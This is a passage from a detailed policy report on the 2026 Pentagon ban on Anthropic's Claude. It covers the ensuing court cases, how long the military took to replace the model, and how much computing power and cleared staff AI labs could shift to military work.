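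The Pentagon's best argument was that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses takes some control over how the military fights away from officials who answer to Congress and the courts. Limits also need interpreting, sometimes in a hurry. If a ship's crew wants a model to rank thirty incoming drones and assign a gun to each, it may be unclear whether that counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) made the same argument about control in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

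Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, probably the January raid in Venezuela. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander who heard about the question might reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object to a future operation.

This is a good argument for refusing to sign Anthropic's contract, since a military shouldn't have to ask its supplier what a clause means in order to plan. It is a weaker argument for punishing the company, because the two limits had applied for about two years and there is no public evidence that they ever stopped a military operation.

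### The ultimatum and the ban

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This is an official finding that a supplier endangers military systems, and it bars the supplier from working on them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

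Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Claude was a danger to the military, while using the Defense Production Act would imply that it was essential. He also exaggerated his alternatives. Other vendors had contracts, but none of their models was in use on classified systems yet.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the ban in a social media post. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity"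 with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, whose cloud hosted Claude for the government.

Civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service that day, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

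In a March 2 memo, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides never closed the deal.

Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but by then a court had suspended most of the penalties.

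### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One law, Section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar risks from "any person", and companies can challenge its use only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

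On March 26 Lin issued an injunction that suspended the Section 3252 designation and both orders. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran, which had begun the day after the ban, helped the government's case. The judges agreed to hear the full case quickly. In the meantime, MeriTalk reported, contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

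At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can choose not to buy it, which would be the "less intrusive" measure that the law tells agencies to consider first. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act fast. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports both arguments. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

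Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct and did not allow Hegseth to order other companies to boycott a supplier.

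A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He reasoned that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish its speech. He also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object afterwards.

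The two courts applied different laws and also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas gave weight to occasions when restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had used the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas thought the exchange over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, while Lin noted that Anthropic had never tried to stop Claude's use in that operation.

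The evidence about sabotage favours Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that a copy of Claude on the military's systems doesn't change, and that the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version. Testing can't fully rule that out, because nobody can try every possible prompt. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other lab's model. OpenAI arguably has more live control over its Pentagon deployment than Anthropic has over Claude, because OpenAI runs its own safety software there.

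The remaining issue is trust, which is harder for a court to judge. A majority of the D.C. Circuit panel was willing to let the Pentagon decide whom it trusts. The "supply-chain risk" label is an odd tool for this purpose. The government more typically gives it to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

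On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling as well.

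For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can use it. The White House made an exception for the NSA, a Pentagon agency, letting it keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials have also disagreed in public. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Michael reaffirmed the blacklist in early September, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic's status.

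Neither case is likely to put Claude back on the military's classified networks, because even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The courts will mostly decide how severely the government can punish a lab that refuses its terms.

### How long the replacement took

The Pentagon had two rival labs, xAI and OpenAI, under contract for classified work on the day of the ban.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ban |
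|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump announces the ban; OpenAI signs for classified networks | 0 |
| Early March | Claude is still the only lab model in use on classified networks | About 7 |
| May 1 | The Pentagon announces classified agreements with eight companies | 63 |
| June 8 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 101 |
| Early July at the latest | Maven has finished moving off Claude | At most about 130 |
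| August 27 | Trump's six-month phase-out period ends | 181 |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90 percent of classified work has moved | 195 |
| September 30 | Michael's target for the rest | 215 |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Maven date is inferred from Michael's statement to reporters on September 10 that the Maven work had moved "months ago", which should mean at least two months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had sworn in June that Grok was running in Maven, which is consistent with that date.

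The Pentagon took six and a half months to move most of its classified work and planned to move all of it in about seven. It narrowly missed both Trump's six-month limit and its own September 1 deadline. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was done.

Michael didn't explain what his 90 percent measured. It could be the share of software tools, users or requests, which might differ widely. If Maven made most of the requests, most of the use could have moved by early July even with many small tools still to switch. Michael also had a reason to make the switch sound smooth, because he had written the memo behind the designation and the case was still in court.

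### What took so long?

No official has published a breakdown of the delay, so the length of each step is partly guesswork. Contracts seem to have caused little of the delay for OpenAI and xAI. Both had signed by the day of the ban, but the Pentagon was still testing their models 101 days later. Google reached its agreement nine weeks after the ban, so contract terms may have mattered more for it.

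Accreditation and testing clearly took some time. According to the Northern District of California's order, the cloud provider and the Pentagon tested the security of each new version of Claude, then gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The lab didn't run these tests, though it responded to feedback. Rival models presumably faced something similar. For a model that helps planners search for missile batteries, testers would need realistic searches with known answers and would need to check what happens when the data are incomplete.

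The Pentagon could replace Claude in 2026 because it had been dealing with the other labs since at least the previous summer. Switching to a lab that nobody had vetted would have taken much longer. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance alone took 18 months, almost three times as long as moving 90 percent of the work off Claude.

Engineers then had to integrate the approved models. Michael said in May that integrating a model into classified systems "is not just putting your software on a public cloud", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Palantir could do much of the work once for everyone on Maven, which may be why Maven finished early. Smaller programs may have had fewer engineers and less attention from senior officials.

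There is very little evidence on retraining users, or on how long teams spent retesting the instructions they had written for Claude. How the military sets up the software can matter more than which model it uses. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, and blamed GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the models to their email. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so this is only a rough guide to the classified systems.

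Some of the delay probably came from a lack of urgency. Claude kept working throughout the phase-out, and the final stages finished close to the deadline, as work with a deadline often does. If Claude had disappeared overnight, the Pentagon would surely have moved faster and accepted more risk. Maven, which took four and a half months or less, is a better guide to how fast the Pentagon can move when a system matters, though even that is longer than the 38-day air campaign against Iran.

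### Depending on one supplier

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from fighting. US forces used Claude in Iran within hours of the ban, and Anthropic could not have switched it off. But the refusal kept Claude off GenAI.mil and denied the Pentagon the terms it wanted. It also forced the Pentagon to rely in wartime on a company it had just labelled a threat, and to spend months of engineers' time removing Claude.

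A lab that wanted to obstruct the military could have done more harm by withdrawing its engineers and refusing to supply new versions, as happened when Google left Project Maven. That would matter little in a war of a few weeks, but in a year-long war, with models improving as fast as they did in 2026, the military could be using a clearly worse model against an enemy with newer ones.

Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, because any lab might lose its lead. By then the Pentagon had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If one of those labs now refused a demand, the military could switch to models it had already approved and connected, which might take days or weeks for the most important tools.

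Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon less if they all object to the same thing. OpenAI and Google also say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, at least without proper human control, and some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. An order that seemed to involve either could meet resistance at several labs at once.

The punishment of Anthropic could also change how other labs respond to a wartime request. After watching a competitor face the loss of billions of dollars, a lab may agree sooner, or it may decide that defense work isn't worth the risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain of what could get them excluded. So far the large companies don't seem to have backed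 away, since eight of them signed classified agreements within about nine weeks of the ban. Smaller firms, which could not survive such a loss, might be more cautious.

The dispute tested the military's adoption of AI models, which is easier than moving a lab's chips and researchers to wartime work. OpenAI could give the military a copy of ChatGPT and keep all its own chips. If the Pentagon had instead wanted 30,000 of OpenAI's training chips, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to refuse, because it would have lost the use of them for as long as the military kept them. A rival lab could not easily have supplied chips instead, because its own would have been in use too. The same goes for experienced researchers.

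The replacement also had advantages that a conversion to classified work would lack: existing secure buildings, software that planners already knew, and an old model that kept running while engineers installed the new ones. Such a conversion would therefore probably take longer than seven months. A conversion to unclassified work would take less than seven months because it would need fewer approvals.

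## How much lab computing could existing ties move to military use?

Existing ties could give the military much more computing for running the labs' models, but very little of it would come from the labs' own chips. The military could get this computing in three ways. The government can copy a model onto a machine it already owns, a cloud company can run the model on chips in its accredited buildings, or the owner of a commercial cluster (a large set of chips wired together) can get the cluster accredited and hand it over. Only a handover would take much computing from a lab, and there is no public record of one.

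### Copying a model to a government machine

The best-documented copy of an AI lab's model on a government computer is on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced a deal to put o1 or another of its reasoning models on the machine (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025), with help from Microsoft (OpenAI, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28, about seven months after the deal was announced, that a newer model, o3, was running there.

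Part of that time was probably spent moving the machine. Venado opened in April 2024 and was used for unclassified science in its first year. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, as it had always planned, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Now that Venado is on that network, installing another OpenAI model should be much quicker.

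OpenAI gave up no chips to run o3 on Venado, a supercomputer whose 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips the government already had. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the chips for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Running o3 reduces the computing time these government scientists have for simulations.

Copying a model onto government computers is fairly quick and requires almost nothing from the lab except staff time, but it only works where the government has suitable machines to spare. The Venado supercomputer belongs to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon would have to ask for a share of it. The lab also has to trust the government with the model file, which is probably its most valuable possession.

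### How many chips does the military need?

A few thousand chips could cover much of the current use. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in his June court statement that Maven's users were processing nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. He equated this to up to 6 million pages of text. That is about a tenth of Maven's peak during the Iran war, though the peak figure may include other networks.

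Suppose one chip handles an average of 1,000 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and writes. That is 86 million tokens a day, so the wartime peak of 20 billion would need about 230 chips running around the clock. At 100 tokens a second, because the model was very large or the chips were old, it would need about 2,300. Covering busy hours would take somewhat more chips in either case.

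| Daily use | Chips at 1,000 tokens a second | Chips at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens (Maven on the top-secret network, June 2026) | 23 | 230 |
| 20 billion tokens (Maven's peak in the Iran war) | 230 | 2,300 |
| 900 billion tokens (another 45-fold rise) | 10,400 | 104,000 |

The speeds in the table are assumptions, and real speeds vary widely. But at any plausible speed, a big cloud company could have found enough chips for the Iran war without asking a lab for help. A long war with China might need far more, and the outcome would then depend on how much classified capacity already existed.

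### Renting space in a classified cloud

Most of the labs' classified work has run in a cloud company's accredited buildings. AWS and Palantir hosted Claude this way. Reuters reported on March 17, 2026, 18 days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, that OpenAI had signed a deal to sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified work. Amazon's chips can run either company's models, so the military didn't lose the hardware when it lost a supplier of models.

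Getting from a contract to a working service took longer. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks dates from February 27, and Maven had moved off Claude by early July at the latest, so replacing the model inside Maven took at most a little over four months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced an unclassified service on February 9, and it went live on the Pentagon's portal nearly seven months later, on August 31. As of mid-June, the launch was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), so it slipped by about eight weeks. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that the launch followed months of security testing.

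Once a model is running in an accredited region, expanding its use can be much faster. If the region has idle chips, the cloud company can load more copies onto them in hours or days. If it doesn't, the company has to install more chips, and the building may lack the power or cooling for them. Several models also have to share the chips. Stanley described Grok as one of four AI models supporting critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI’s unpermitted gas turbines*. A large model may need eight or more chips to hold it in memory, so keeping four models loaded in every region takes up some capacity even when no one is using them.

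Amazon has announced by far the largest expansion of this capacity. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which is for sensitive unclassified work. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 chips. Even a tenth of those chips would easily cover the 900-billion-token day in the table at the faster speed.

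There are good reasons to discount Amazon's figure. The company said "up to", gave no completion date and didn't divide the total between classified and unclassified regions. It planned to break ground in 2026, so hardly any of this capacity could have existed when the Iran war began, and most of the buildings might still be unfinished if there were a war in 2027. Some of the capacity will also go to civilian agencies, since Amazon's examples included drug discovery and energy research.

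The government's own plans include the Pentagon's request for nearly $30 billion and the spy agencies' $9 billion. The Army is also pursuing its own data centres, after a call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). Adding these amounts to Amazon's $50 billion could count some money twice, because agencies may spend part of theirs on renting Amazon's new chips.

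If even half of this build-out is completed, the military will have less need to take a lab's chips in an emergency. But labs can't buy or rent the chips that go into classified buildings. When chips are scarce, the build-out could slow the labs' growth a little for years, without any lab having to halt a training run.

### OpenAI's cloud-only rule

OpenAI limits where the Pentagon can run its models. Under the February 2026 agreement, OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs, and doesn't install them on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those on a drone or a vehicle.

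A classified site that hosts OpenAI's models therefore needs chips, a copy of the model, and OpenAI's classifiers running alongside it. If an officer asks ChatGPT to combine a hundred reports on a port, one classifier may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before the officer sees it. Classifiers are much smaller than the models they check, so they should add only modestly to the number of chips required.

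Updating the classifiers is harder on a closed network because OpenAI can't send a new version over the internet. Security staff have to inspect the file before someone brings it across from the unclassified side. To find out why a classifier blocked a request, a cleared OpenAI employee has to look at the record inside the classified system. Each new site would need these arrangements, though the work should get easier after the first few.

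The rule also limits where extra computing would help. In a war with China, US ships and island bases could lose their satellite links and be cut off from a model in a distant data centre. Servers on the ships and bases would solve that problem, but OpenAI's current terms appear to rule them out. The military could instead run a downloadable model such as Meta's Llama on those servers, or OpenAI could agree to change the terms.

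Venado is harder to classify because it is a government machine, but it sits in a data centre and many users share it, like a cloud. The Energy Department's deal came a year before the Pentagon's, and Los Alamos's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI running safety checks there. OpenAI may have been willing to give nuclear scientists a copy of its model on terms it wouldn't offer military commanders. If the Pentagon wanted the same arrangement on its own machines during a war, the Venado deal would at least be a precedent.

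OpenAI's statement that the NSA and similar agencies would need a new agreement also matters for computing, because these agencies collect enormous numbers of messages and recordings and could well become the heaviest users of all. Under the published terms, the NSA couldn't start running ChatGPT on a spare cluster on the first day of a war, even if the cluster was fully accredited.

### Handing over a commercial cluster

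A handover would give the military far more of a lab's computing than the other routes would, but it would take the longest. Suppose a lab is training its next model on 20,000 chips in a rented hall, and the Pentagon wants the hall for Secret work. The lab can save its progress and stop the run in minutes. Before anyone can load classified files, the hall's owner must then remove other customers' data, disconnect the hall from its commercial network and connect it to the military's. It must also secure the building, replace uncleared technicians with cleared US citizens and let the government inspect the result.

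Nobody has published a case of a commercial data hall being converted to classified work, so the times given here are judgements. Los Alamos offers a useful comparison because it moved Venado, a large working machine, from open science to a classified network. But it had planned the move from the start and already had a secure site and cleared staff. A commercial owner without a secure site or cleared staff might need about a year, even if the government waived much of the paperwork. An owner who had designed the hall for a possible handover might need two or three months.

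CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to the biggest AI labs, is gaining some of the experience needed to move lab computing to military use. In July 2026 it announced that it would run its AI platform inside secure data centres for US defense and intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle accreditation and security design. Constantin argues that the constraint is clearance rather than chips.

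CoreWeave hosts the labs' commercial work, and its classified cloud project means it will also know how to run the same software in a secure building. The project doesn't hand over any cluster that a lab is using. But if the commercial and secure sites have similar equipment, CoreWeave could move staff, spare parts and perhaps whole racks of chips between them. Moving racks into an accredited building might well be faster than accrediting the building they came from, as long as the accredited building has enough electricity.

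A lab could do unclassified military work on its existing chips much sooner. For example, it might use public code to train a model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations, then give the finished model to the military to run on classified systems, so that the training site never holds classified information. A willing lab could start this within days, and it would be real conversion because the lab would have stopped other work to do it. In the first few months of a war, this is probably the only way the military could make much use of a lab's largest clusters.

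Getting the chips back could also be slow. The government would have to make sure no classified data remained on the equipment, and might prefer to destroy the storage drives. A lab asked to lend 20,000 chips for three months might expect to lose them for longer, which would give it another reason to refuse.

### What $200 million buys

The labs' Pentagon contracts are far too small to pay for a large handover of computing power. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, set a ceiling of $200 million for each lab, and OpenAI's original agreement ran for two years, according to The Intercept. That is $100 million a year if spent evenly. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, this would pay for about 33 million chip-hours a year, or about 3,800 chips running continuously.

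How much computing a contract buys depends heavily on the rental price, which is higher for new chips and secure buildings and lower with a long commitment. The contract also has to pay for engineers, testing and briefings, so the last column of this table assumes that only half the money goes to chips.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chips running all year | Chips if half the money pays for people |
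|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5,700 | 2,900 |
| $3 | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| $6 | 1,900 | 950 |
| $10 | 1,100 | 570 |

If a chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the full contract would pay for more chips than Maven needed at its wartime peak in all of these cases. At 100 tokens a second, it would do so only at $2, or at $3 if all the money went to chips.

Labs don't publish full inventories of their chips, but the leading ones probably have several hundred thousand each in 2026, counting those they rent. 3,800 chips would be just under 4 percent of a fleet of 100,000 and 0.4 percent of a fleet of a million. The biggest US technology companies are spending $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or $100 million about every 80 minutes.

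The money the Pentagon had actually committed would buy very little computing. Each lab got about $2 million at signing, or $1 million a year. At $3 an hour per chip, that would keep about 38 chips running around the clock, if the lab spent none of it on staff.

### Who controls the chips?

Labs differ in how much of their computing they own. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. xAI runs its Colossus 2 site for its own use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

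xAI would therefore be the simplest lab to approach about a handover, since one company controls the model, the chips and the building. Stanley has already named Colossus 2 as a source of extra capacity in a crisis, though the Pentagon would pay for it with a later Grok.

If a lab rents its chips, the Pentagon would need both the lab and the cloud company to agree to hand them over, unless the law gave the military's order priority. Suppose OpenAI rents 50,000 chips and the Pentagon wants 10,000 of them. OpenAI can agree to stop using them, but only the cloud company can rewire the building or let inspectors in. The cloud company, in turn, would break its contract if it took the chips back without OpenAI's consent.

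The Pentagon could get chips that nobody has rented yet by dealing only with the cloud company. Large cloud companies receive new chips constantly, and if one sent the next three months' deliveries to a Secret region instead of a commercial one, the military could gain tens of thousands of chips without interrupting a lab's work. The lab's promised expansion would arrive late. This wouldn't meet a strict test of conversion, since the lab wouldn't have stopped any existing work, but the effect on its next model could be much the same. A lab would also find this kind of loss the hardest to resist, because it might not have a firm claim on those particular chips.

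A cloud company's deals with the government may therefore matter more for computing than a lab's. In June, AWS offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). That limit exceeds the combined $800 million ceiling of the four labs' prototype agreements. At $3 an hour per chip, $1 billion would pay for about 38,000 chips for a year, though agencies may well spend the credits on ordinary storage and software.

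### Who gets the chips when a region is full?

The existing agreements would save time at the start of a war, because the Pentagon already has models it can order, terms the companies have accepted and approved places to run the models. The May agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, and DISA defined Level 7 as Top Secret in an April notice, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026). If the Pentagon used that definition in May, the companies can supply even its Top Secret networks. However, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that when the agreements were announced, some of the companies were under contract while others were still finalising the details.

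None of the published terms reserves chips for the military, so a surge could run short of them once the accredited regions fill up. A military command, an intelligence agency and a weapons maker might all want more of the same cloud company's classified capacity at the same time, and it isn't publicly known who would have to wait. The new AWS Secret cloud gives contractors a place to run classified work, which is useful for designing weapons, but it may also add to the competition for chips.

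Keeping spare chips in secure buildings would be expensive. At $3 an hour, holding 5,000 idle chips for a year would cost about $131 million, more than the $100 million a year that one lab's contract allows if its ceiling is spread evenly. Renting them to commercial customers in the meantime would cover the cost, but DISA's rules don't allow commercial customers on Level 6 infrastructure. The Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve, which is meant to avoid this problem by certifying commercial data centres in advance. A cloud company would probably have to build a hall to classified standards, hire cleared staff, and rent the hall out until the Pentagon needed it. The government would have to pay for the extra security but not for idle chips, and the company would need a clause in its customers' contracts that let it take the hall back.

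## Which lab staff could move to military work, and how soon?

More chips in a secure building are of little use without people to install models and fix problems. A lab could put its few engineers with security clearances on military work within days. Its other US citizens would probably need about a month to get temporary access to Secret information, and most of its foreign staff could help only with unclassified work.

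### Engineers inside the military

OpenAI has the most explicit public arrangement for placing staff with the military. It supplies forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation. Under the February 2026 contract document that The Intercept obtained, these engineers help government employees install and use OpenAI's models, and can go to combatant commands, service components and theatre components. A combatant command runs US military operations in one region, such as the Pacific, or of one kind, such as transport. The components are headquarters beneath it, and some may be close to the fighting.

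Suppose a model at a Pacific headquarters keeps confusing two classes of supply ship. An engineer on site can read the classified request, correct the instructions the software gives the model, and have it working by evening. An engineer in San Francisco can't see the request, so they have to wait for someone to write an unclassified description of the problem.

The released contract text permits these postings without setting a number, so the same clause could cover ten engineers or two hundred. OpenAI's public statement doesn't give a number either.

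OpenAI also promises to keep security-cleared safety and alignment researchers involved, partly to improve the systems over time. (Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend.) Both groups are harder to replace than engineers who install software, so even a modest Pentagon deployment takes a little of their time away from research.

A few technical people working beside military users can get a lot done quickly. During the Iran war, technology experts embedded at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of apps, according to Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Such experts needn't come from an AI lab, though, and a command that can get them elsewhere has less reason to ask a lab for staff.

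The labs also have teams that sell to the government and support it. Poulson reports that Anthropic hired Steve Sloss, formerly of Palantir, to pitch its models to US intelligence agencies. OpenAI has had a training contract with Cyber Command. In a war, these teams would know which officials to call and how to teach new users, but they probably couldn't do much to retrain a model or run it on unfamiliar chips.

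### Detachment 201

The Army has put a few technology executives in uniform through Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit it created in June 2025. The first four members were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They serve as part-time senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

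All four became lieutenant colonels. According to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025), they had a four-week training course and were to serve one weekend a month. Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* says members must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely. The unit has had seven members since June 2026, so their combined minimum is 784 hours a year, less than half of what one full-time employee works.

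Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called the first members of Detachment 201 "deployable assets", but so far the Army has used them mostly as consultants. Their advice might still be useful. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Miller said they had helped plan how to send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. They had also worked on finding weak points in munitions supply chains and adapting self-driving car technology for military robots.

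Conflict-of-interest rules limit how much they could help turn a lab to wartime work. Members must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, lawyers review each task, and members can't take part in choosing vendors. Miller said that Sankar could not deal with any AI programs in his reserve role and had advised on managing talent instead. These rules are sensible for people with large shareholdings in military suppliers, but they also mean that Bosworth, who presumably knows a great deal about Meta's chips and engineers, couldn't use his Army position to arrange for the military to get them.

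The detachment's link to the frontier labs has weakened too. Weil announced in April 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). McGrew had left OpenAI before he joined the Army. The three members added in June came from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Reddit. That left Bosworth as the only member working at a frontier lab.

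The Army's faster recruiting may matter more than the seven officers. It now takes about six months to bring in a skilled civilian as an officer, down from more than 18, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). That would be useful in a long war, but in one as short as the air campaign against Iran, the new officers would arrive after the fighting had ended.

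### How long a clearance takes

A lab employee who needs to see classified information normally waits at least half a year for a final clearance. In 2026 the average wait for contractors' staff was 197 days for Secret and 243 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances. The figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most government background investigations.

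| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision on the results | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision on a security clearance now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA says AI is helping to cut background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official there described using AI for very small decisions and then passing the result to a person. But even if investigations took no time, the average Secret case would still take 138 days and the average Top Secret case 146, unless the agency also sped up its decisions.

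Older statistics look better because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* excluded those cases when it reported that the average investigation for high-risk jobs, including those that need Top Secret access, had fallen from 157 days to 60. Slow cases may be unusually common at AI labs, because investigators look closely at foreign relatives, property and travel, and the labs hire from all over the world. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai, became a US citizen and visits her parents there every year can apply for a clearance, but she should expect a longer wait than average.

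For a citizen with a simpler background, temporary access is much faster. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency routinely considers every applicant from a cleared contractor for an interim clearance and decides as the investigation begins, after reviewing the applicant's questionnaire and other records. That decision can come within 5 to 10 days of a properly completed questionnaire, according to ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* If starting the case takes the usual three weeks, the whole process would take about a month.

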